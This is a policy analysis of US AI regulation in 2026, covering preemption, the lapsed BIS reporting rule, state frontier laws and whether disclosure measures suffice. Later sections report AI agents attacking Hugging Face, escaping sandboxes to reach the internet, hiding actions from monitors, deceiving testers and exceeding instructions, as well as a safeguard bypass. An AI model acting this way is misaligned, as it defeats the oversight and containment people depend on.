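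Disagreement over whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor for state rules can stop a bill even if both sides like everything else in it. Suppose an industry group prefers a ceiling to no law, but prefers no law to a floor, because a floor would add federal duties and still leave it with fifty sets of state rules. A safety group prefers a floor to no law, but prefers no law to a ceiling, because a ceiling would end the Illinois audits and block anything stronger. Each version is then worse than no law for one of the groups, so they could spend years blocking each other's bills even if both sincerely support disclosure, audits and reporting.

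Nobody knows how many people really have these preferences. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) addresses whether the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, would accept a floor. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that preemption "for its own sake" wasn't the objective, and that companies needed a harmonised national approach. At the same event, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. If Congress did that, states would have less reason to add rules and companies would face fewer differences between states, so the choice between floor and ceiling would matter less. But some of Obernolte's supporters want a federal law because they think the strongest state rules are too strong.

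AVERI's suggestion about timing seems a more promising compromise. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that Congress could displace state laws at once but would need years to develop audit methods and train assessors. In the meantime, developers might not be subject to any working state or federal law. Delaying preemption until the federal system works would close that gap, though people who want states to have a permanent right to go further would still object.

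At the 1 December event, Fiefia, Schruers and Butler each held a different view of preemption, and none predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders gave a speech calling AI a national emergency and demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Such demands could help the FRONTIER Act pass by making it look moderate, or they could persuade some Democrats to hold out for more.

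### Do companies back mild rules to avoid strict ones?

Companies have an obvious reason to support laws that require what they already do. Critics suspect that companies also support mild laws because such laws let legislators say they have dealt with AI and give companies an argument against anything stricter.

Anthropic's support for transparency rules fits both readings. Its 2025 *The need for transparency in frontier AI* says that "views differ" on whether AI could pose catastrophic risks and that transparency would help governments decide whether they need further regulation. This is close to the argument for incompletely theorized agreements. But Anthropic proposed that companies publish a safety framework and a system card for each new model, and it was already doing both.

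One useful test is whether a company supports rules that would constrain it in new ways. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself, and other people in the industry immediately attacked the idea. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. A company might say this because it wants to slow down but fears its rivals, or because it hopes to slow its rivals. Legislators don't need to know which motive applies if the rule is a good one.

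Another test of this support is whether it depends on preempting state laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which displaced no stricter state law. OpenAI has asked for a tougher California law but has also proposed a blueprint for federal rules that would displace state ones, so its position is harder to read. CCIA has opposed individual state bills, including a broad Connecticut bill that the governor signed anyway. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects, on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI.

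So far, mild laws haven't prevented stricter ones. Illinois went further than California within a year, and in September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The charge that companies support light rules to buy time is much stronger against a federal ceiling, because it would make stricter state laws on the same subjects illegal. People who suspect companies of this have more reason to worry about the preemption clause than about the companies' support for the disclosure rules that come with it.

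The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX praised a proposal from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but think such rules leave out market power and surveillance. People who share those concerns might gain little from the measures that everyone else agrees on.

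### What voters say

In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, cited by Hendrix, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. A majority in both parties is unusual for a question about regulation. But the survey result doesn't show which rules people want. Someone could want more regulation because they worry about their job or their child's use of chatbots, without knowing about incident reporting.

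The midterm elections of November 2026 are even harder to interpret. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined the two subjects, we can't tell from the figure how many of those voters were thinking about data centres and how many about dangerous models.

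Voters have passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The complaints behind such measures are mostly local. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a bill that would address electricity costs, water use, farmland and secret deals with officials. In September the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill asking state regulators to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). By then, no frontier safety bill had reached the House floor, even though Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped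 the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and become part of a package ready for a vote in December.

Concerns about data centres and about catastrophic AI risk overlap. Butler says that voters increasingly connect AI, surveillance and data centres, and one new member of Congress from Michigan campaigned both against a local data centre and for a pause in AI development. A legislator who won office by campaigning on electricity bills may therefore be open to AI safety legislation. But if companies start paying for their own power lines, some of this support could disappear, because it never had much to do with catastrophic risk.

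A new House caucus, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is more directly concerned with safety. It has two Democratic chairs, one Republican chair, and more than two dozen members, about 6% of the House. It plans to help write bills and to investigate serious AI incidents for Congress. Joining the caucus doesn't commit anyone to vote for a particular bill.

From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House, so they could pass Trahan's version there without Republican votes. In the Senate they will have 56, and most bills need 60 votes to proceed. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, including perhaps 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. Trahan would find it harder to win those Republican votes without Obernolte's support.

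## Whether shared measures survive a change of government

A measure with support from several camps can still disappear after the next election. This matters most for measures that preserve options, because their benefits come later. In a hypothetical case, a country sets up a testing team that it will first badly need in eight years. If two new governments take office before then, and each has a 40% chance of abolishing the team, the team has a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of still existing when it is needed. Its expected benefit is then about a third of what its founders would calculate if they ignored politics.

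The United States has provided the clearest test so far, because President Trump undid much of President Biden's AI policy in 2025.

### What Trump revoked and what continued

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Representative Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, said at a hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that the order gave more than 50 federal agencies over 100 tasks (*White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office wrote guidance on how they should use and buy AI. Companies building the most powerful models had to share their safety test results with the government.

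Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. He had promised this in his campaign platform, which described the order as imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". The revocation halted the companies' duty to submit test results and the rule that would have made that duty permanent, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. Three days later, Trump issued a second order directing his advisers to find anything else done under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, as The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) explains.

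Much of Biden's executive order on AI safety had already served its purpose when Trump rescinded it. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had finished their reports and that anyone could still use them. Much of the order's work on standards had also followed orders Trump signed in his first term.

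The government's AI testing centre survived too. It opened as the AI Safety Institute on the same day as Biden's order but had a separate legal foundation, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) said it had about 30 staff and called its future doubtful. The administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, dropping the word "safety". It became CAISSI in 2026. The centre still tests models but no longer publishes its results, so the public has lost much of what it gained when the centre opened.

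At first, Trump also left in place a week-old Biden order to speed up data centre construction. When reporters asked about it, he said, "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like." He could have revoked this order as easily as the other one, so its legal form doesn't explain why he kept it.

### The reporting rule that never took effect

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected safety information from AI developers through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have applied to anyone planning a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations, or acquiring a cluster of computers capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. (At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster that size would complete 10^26 operations in about 12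 days.)

A company planning to start such a run in September would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions would have covered:

- the company's training plans and how it protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were secured
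- the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and what the company did about them
- anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability or to national security.

BIS could also have asked follow-up questions, which the company would have had seven days to answer. The company would have kept filing every quarter until it had gone seven quarters in a row with no activity to report. The answers would have been confidential. The filings would have given federal officials months of warning before a large training run, which the state disclosure laws don't provide.

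Winter and Bullock describe the burden as an email every few months, but this leaves out the questions companies would have had to answer. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Two business groups thought this was too low. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, each company would have needed only about two full-time employees, a small expense for a company that can afford such a training run. The possible penalties were more serious than the workload, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) warned that a company that failed to report could face criminal prosecution.

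The BIS rule is a strong example of a bridging measure. The business groups did not ask BIS to abandon it. CCIA (2024), the technology trade group, supported the effort but wanted reports once or twice a year, 60 days to answer questions, and a more secure way to submit information than email. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. Winter and Bullock say that OpenAI and Anthropic also suggested changes to the content and frequency of the reports without objecting to the basic idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), one of the organisations most pessimistic about misaligned AI, thought a quarterly schedule was generally appropriate.

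The strongest objections to the reporting requirement came from people who would never have had to file a report. Biden had based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. At the 2024 hearing, Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" She argued that the Act's powers were for wars and temporary emergencies, and that the new power had no natural end because AI was not going away.

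Twenty state attorneys general had already written to the Commerce Secretary that the Act lets the government encourage production but not regulate new technology. In the letter, quoted by Fox News, they called the reports a pretext for finding out who was developing AI and pressing those developers to change their models to suit the administration. BIS answered that the Act also authorises the government to study the industries that supply its armed forces, and that the armed forces need to know whether AI models are reliable and secure.

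The attorneys general's fear looked more reasonable after February 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Lawfare notes that Biden had used the Act's power to gather information, whereas Hegseth probably meant its much stronger power to compel production. This time two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had not passed the Act for such a purpose. The Act is a poor basis for a lasting reporting duty because each party distrusts it when the other holds the presidency.

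In its October 2024 *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, the Center for AI Policy supported the rule but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. Congress did not do so. BIS had taken more than ten months to propose the rule and hadn't finished it when Trump took office, 101 days after the deadline for comments. Officials could therefore drop the rule by leaving it unfinished. By December 2026 the federal government had adopted voluntary testing and incident reporting, but no mandatory replacement for the rule.

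Finishing the rule might have delayed its repeal. The Biden administration published its AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI chips, five days before Biden left office. The Commerce Department announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. But Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that officials did not send the White House a final rule to rescind parts of it until February 2026, and withdrew that rule in March. A published rule is evidently harder to repeal formally. That may not make much difference in practice, because an agency can decline to enforce a rule it wants to repeal.

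### Why state laws were harder to remove

A president acting alone can revoke a predecessor's executive order, but displacing a state law generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That margin overstates the agreement, since senators who favoured the moratorium had little reason to vote for it once it was sure to lose. Its supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill in December, and failed again. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the Republican Josh Hawley calling it "a terrible provision". According to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), more than 280 state lawmakers from both parties had signed a letter against a ban, and 36 attorneys general had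 made similar appeals.

Many of these people were defending the right of states to legislate, whatever they thought of any particular AI law. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, complained that Congress wanted to block the states for ten years without proposing its own rules, and he called this an "AI amnesty".

After the second failure, Trump tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, had the attorney general set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" can lose some federal broadband money. ExecutiveGov notes that the order also had federal agencies consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI, so the idea behind Biden's abandoned rule had some appeal even to this administration.

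DeSantis responded that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", as quoted in E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. A critic in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO* argued that the Supreme Court has barred presidents from changing the conditions on state grants after the fact. If so, the threat to broadband money is weaker than it sounds, though a state that needs the money may not want to risk losing it.

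The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, joined the effort on 1 July 2026. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a 29 November review of these disputes, lists no court ruling on the task force's challenges or the FTC's theory.

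Colorado's 2024 act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a milder one that relies on notices, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing alone doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, but a state may well decide that a demanding law isn't worth years in court.

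The frontier safety laws have held up better. California's and New York's were still law in December 2026, and Illinois passed a stricter one after Trump's order. But White House opposition stopped a similar bill in Utah. Federal pressure seems to work better against bills than against laws already passed.

### Promises and postponements

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

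The Biden administration had obtained similar promises in 2023, when Google, Meta, OpenAI and others publicly welcomed outside oversight. Two presidents who disagreed about most AI policy therefore both persuaded large developers to accept outside scrutiny in principle, which is decent evidence that the idea can survive a change of government. Three years later, however, the companies' commitment to the White House was still voluntary.

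A company can also drop a promise without an election. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that keeps such a promise alone is held back while its rivals carry on. California's disclosure law makes such promises only slightly firmer, since a developer can still rewrite its framework if it explains why.

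Even the European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act. The Act would have imposed duties on many high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, from August 2026. Six days before they were due to apply, an amending law took effect that postponed them to December 2027, and others to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Legislators thus delayed the more expensive duties and added prohibitions that few people would oppose.

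### What it takes to undo each kind of measure

| Instrument | What it takes to undo | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | A decision by the company | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
| Executive order | Another executive order | Biden's main AI order lasted less than 15 months |
| Agency rule | Nothing if unfinished; usually a new rulemaking if final | BIS abandoned its reporting rule |
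| Appropriation | Congress lets the money run out | The US testing centre continues on a small budget |
| State statute | A new state law, a court ruling or an act of Congress | Colorado weakened its act; the three frontier safety laws remain |
| Federal statute | A new act of Congress, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional | Congress has not passed a frontier safety law |
| EU regulation | A Commission proposal, approved by Parliament and member states | The EU postponed its high-risk duties |

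Undoing the instruments lower in the table generally requires more people to agree. But officials can stop enforcing a law even if it hasn't been repealed. For example, a new California Attorney General who disliked SB 53 could choose not to enforce it. Companies would still take a risk by breaking it, since the next Attorney General might be stricter.

Durable measures also make mistakes last longer. Winter and Bullock argue against early regulation partly because regulatory regimes are "much stickier" than people expect. The Defense Production Act is one example. Congress passed it in 1950 and has extended it many times, and two administrations have tried to apply it to AI, which its drafters could not have foreseen. People who fear power concentration should therefore want limits on the government to last, but may prefer new government powers to expire unless Congress renews them.

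If passed, the FRONTIER Act would move disclosure, audits and incident reporting from the top of the table to near the bottom, because it would be much harder to repeal than Biden's order was to revoke. It would still depend on Congress to fund the officials who read the reports, and on the president's appointees to act on the reports.

### What predicts survival

Legal form explains much of why some measures survive a change of government and others don't, but not all of it. Trump ended Biden's order in a day and BIS never finished its rule, while two attempts in Congress and an executive order failed to remove the states' frontier safety laws. However, Trump left the data centre order in place, and Colorado rewrote its own statute.

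Some measures outlast others with the same legal form partly because **a constituency depends on them**. Broad acceptance may be enough to get a measure adopted, but keeping it requires somebody who would object loudly to losing it. Technology companies wanted the data centres, and state officials had their own powers to protect. The companies that commented on the reporting rule were willing to put up with it but had little reason to fight for it. Safety groups wanted the rule, but they had little to show the public because the earlier reports were confidential and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, little was known about how they worked in practice.

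**A name without partisan associations** may have helped the testing centre, which kept working after "safety" was removed from its name. The reporting duty, by contrast, was part of a very long order that also covered algorithmic discrimination, and the attorneys general warned that the order would bring "partisan purposes" into technical decisions. Even Mace praised the parts that strengthened the government's AI workforce, but Trump revoked the whole order. Separate, narrower orders might have given him less reason to revoke everything. However, the testing centre's separate legal foundation could explain its survival just as well as its new name.

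**Low cost** is the least reliable of the four. The reporting rule would have been among the cheapest measures in this report, and it didn't survive its first change of president. When a rule affects only 15 companies, few voters notice if it is dropped. Colorado kept notices but dropped more demanding duties, and the EU delayed some of its costliest rules, which is some evidence that low cost helps. It may make companies less likely to oppose a measure, but it does little to deter a president who objects to where the measure came from.

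All this rests on only nine cases, counting the state frontier laws as one: Biden's main order, the reporting rule, the testing centre, the data centre order, the chip export rule, the frontier laws, Colorado's act, the EU's high-risk duties and Anthropic's pledge. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so nine cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Only the first five involved a change of government, and it was the same change each time. A different president might have kept the reporting rule and closed the testing centre.

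The accord, the voluntary testing framework and the challenges to state laws all come from Trump's administration. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could abandon any of them as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order, and might be tempted to do so even where the two parties want much the same thing.

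## Whether shared measures are enough for those most worried

A measure can survive every election and still do too little about the danger someone fears most. Disclosure, incident reporting, testing and government expertise help people learn about a danger, but a warning prevents harm only if someone with the power to act on it does so in time.

### From a warning to a decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's new model will cause a catastrophe unless the government stops it. The chance that information about the danger reaches officials is 0.5. If it does, the chance that they understand it is 0.6. The chance that they have legal authority to stop the model is 0.3, and the chance that they then act in time is 0.5. The chance that they prevent the catastrophe is

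0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.045, or 4.5%

| | Information arrives | Officials understand it | Authority exists | Action comes in time | Catastrophe prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4.5% |
| Better information and expertise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 12% |
| More authority only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.5% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |

Better information and expertise alone add about 8 percentage points to the chance of preventing the catastrophe, and authority alone adds 9. Together they add 32, because information is more valuable with the power to act, and that power is more valuable with good information. Supporters of the shared measures can fairly say that the measures nearly triple the chance of prevention, but someone who is very worried can fairly reply that 88% of such catastrophes would still happen.

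A company can also stop without an order. Suppose that when officials understand a danger but cannot order a stop, companies agree to stop half the time. The third number then rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and the total with better information is 26%. If competition makes companies agree only one time in ten, the total falls to 15%. The effect of the shared measures therefore depends heavily on whether companies act on warnings voluntarily.

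The calculation leaves out the harm officials could do by using their authority when there is no danger. It also treats the steps as independent, although a company might tell a regulator less if it knew the regulator could shut it down.

### A system that hides its aims

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its leaders want an international halt, which governments would enforce by destroying illegal data centres if they had to.

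In MIRI's worst case, a system behaves well until nobody can stop it. Disclosure and incident reports would then give no warning, and weight security would at best delay the system's escape.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are less confident than MIRI about the outcome, but they reach a similar conclusion about monitoring in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They call incident reporting and monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, because in the most severe cases people may be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it.

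They also graded 19 studies of properties that could lead to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Overall, they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence, not the probability. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the incidents of 2026 may have strengthened the case. None of the studies gave strong reason to think that its results would carry over to real use. For the most dangerous properties, researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly, because they would have to let a dangerous system operate in the real world. A government that waits for conclusive proof may therefore never get it.

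The American bill closest to MIRI's position is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), it would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt work on some advanced models. Companies would need a new federal department's approval to develop or distribute others, and people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill, which remains in committee, also calls for international agreements, since an American ban wouldn't bind anyone else.

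People can agree about what the shared measures do and still disagree about whether they are enough. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% and another at 95%, and both think the measures would cut it by a fifth. The chance would fall to 8% for the first and 76% for the second. The pessimist expects a far larger benefit, 19 percentage points compared with 2, but also has far more reason to demand something else.

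### Misuse and resilience

For people who fear biological misuse, the worst case is an engineered pandemic started with help from a model that anyone can download. Government testers might see the danger some months ahead, and strong security might keep the first model capable of this from being stolen. But once criminals have an equally capable open-weight model, officials can't shut it down.

Specialists in biological risk therefore tend to want protection at other points. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health agencies could watch for new diseases and stockpile protective equipment. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are good candidates for no-regret measures too. The equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing known weaknesses within hours, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised after AISI's test.

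In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their general approach, meaning that societies should get better at withstanding and recovering from harm. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that creates single points of failure. The shared measures come closest to satisfying them, because they see transparency as useful and don't expect a sudden jump to uncontrollable systems. Most of the measures they would add are for hospitals, power companies and other defenders to carry out. MIRI would object that no hospital or power company can prepare for a system that outthinks all of them, so the dispute depends on whether anyone is likely to build such a system soon.

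### A seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues fear that a few insiders will have exclusive access to the most capable systems. The disclosure laws reveal little about such access. In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed improvements, including a requirement that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This would make it harder for a company to hide a project that was advancing much faster than its public models.

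The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and it suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies. A METR staff member had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them.

Giving the government more authority has both benefits and risks here. The calculation was based on the assumption that officials wanted to prevent the catastrophe, but a head of state planning a coup would use the authority to shut down rival developers. People who fear this therefore want courts, legislators and competing companies to have access to frontier systems too, and want legal limits on how governments use AI, but the shared measures provide neither.

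### Who decided to stop in 2026

The pauses of 2026 show how developers act on warnings when the law doesn't require them to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what the company stopped after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately halted the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet, and let each project resume only after checking it. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

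OpenAI attributed the decision to the attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. It did not cite a legal order. METR and Redwood's researchers published their findings eight days later, so publication can't have prompted the decision. Outside pressure may still have mattered, because state attorneys general were asking questions and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

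These decisions were expensive. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. A company under more financial strain, or with a rival close behind, might have decided differently.

Anthropic at first decided differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in mid-August it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Perhaps the two companies' systems called for different precautions, but no public official had the job of checking.

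In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, set its own conditions for resuming, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days after it had stopped. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it had agents try to break out of its research systems, and that some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training.

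Outside reviewers had less influence over the restart. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood reported on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, that they had found several other weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

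OpenAI also relied on its own judgment when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. Its tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its instructions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had set that standard itself and could have lowered it.

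In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for its customers. The order came after someone, apparently Amazon, found a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the method "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

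The department lifted the controls 18 days later. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

A president can therefore find a legal way to stop a release quickly. But export law controls what foreigners can obtain, so it is poorly suited to dealing with a model that misbehaves inside an American company. Officials could have disrupted OpenAI's research by barring its foreign employees from using a model, but the remaining staff could have kept training it. None of the state frontier safety laws allowed an official to order the August pause, decide when training could resume in October, or block GPT-6.1 Astra because it had deceived its testers.

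### Developers who want more than disclosure

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower growth in AI capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators at companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking global cooperation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. The essay and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter suggest that some people at the leading companies don't think disclosure is enough, though their companies already publish safety frameworks.

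Embedded evaluators would provide better information, but the rest of Amodei's plan is about what companies and governments do with it. A company can invite evaluators on its own, as Anthropic promised to do, but it can't make its competitors slow down. An agreement among competitors to slow down together might break antitrust law. Winter and Bullock suggest legal protection for companies that share certain safety information with one another, but an agreement to slow down would go much further.

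President Trump dismissed the idea two days later. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and said the claim that AI will destroy the world was a "hoax". A more ordinary reason for suspicion is that a slowdown could protect the companies that are already ahead. But self-interested companies can still be right, and these had just spent several weeks bearing the expense of their own pauses.

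### Substitutes or stepping stones

Some people who want a halt or strict licensing worry that legislators will pass milder laws instead. Legislators have limited time, and a disclosure law may let them tell voters that they have dealt with AI. In mid-September, for example, the House had one week left before its election break. Members had introduced a bill to let the government order AI shutdowns, and had announced a much milder one that would ask NIST to write guidelines on controlling AI agents. Both followed the Hugging Face attack, and a Congress that passed only the milder bill could still claim to have responded.

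The opposing view is that mild laws provide the evidence, staff and legal definitions that a stricter law needs. A legislature can shorten a reporting deadline more easily than it can create a reporting system during a crisis.

The choice depends on how much a mild law changes the chance of a strict one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict law is worth 50 points, a mild law by itself is worth 3, and the strict law has a 10% chance of passing if the mild one doesn't pass first. Waiting for the strict law is then worth 5 points on average. Passing the mild law first is better as long as the strict law's chance stays above about 4%. If the mild law raises that chance to 15%, passing it first is worth about 10 points on average, twice as much as waiting.

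Now suppose someone thinks the strict law is worth 500 points because it would prevent human extinction. For that person, the mild law does more harm than good if it lowers the strict law's chance of passing from 10% to below about 9.5%. This helps explain why people who are very worried about AI can oppose a law they think would do some good, even if they only slightly suspect that it would displace a stricter one.

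California offers the best evidence so far for the stepping-stone view. About 14 months after Newsom signed SB 53, his panel recommended cutting the law's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and letting the state order emergency shutdowns. Under the proposals, the state would also set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to companies, and could cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

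SB 53 made some of this easier by giving the panel definitions and a reporting system to build on. But the panel came after a series of attacks by AI agents, and Newsom is widely expected to run for president, so he might have asked for stronger rules even if SB 53 had never passed. The recommendations also aren't binding, and the legislature hasn't voted on them yet.

Federal politics gives the displacement view a little more support. Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six companies signed their voluntary accord. But Trump had already rejected the premise of a stricter law, so the accord probably didn't replace one he would have signed. As with "no regrets" in the climate debate, the accord may mainly have made a refusal to regulate look like a programme of action.

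A law can also combine the two approaches. Lau and colleagues describe a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, that includes mandatory incident reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If information and authority each make the other more valuable, people who are very worried have good reason to ask for both in one bill.

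### Should the stricter camps support them anyway?

Winter and Bullock think shared measures are enough for those most worried about AI. They wrote in April 2026 that sweeping policies, such as a treaty banning frontier AI development, had "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon in the United States or Europe. They also think such policies are bad, but they argue that people who disagree should still support disclosure, testing and the other shared measures while campaigning for more. Their argument works well for anyone who thinks the milder laws won't hurt that campaign, since supporting them means giving up nothing.

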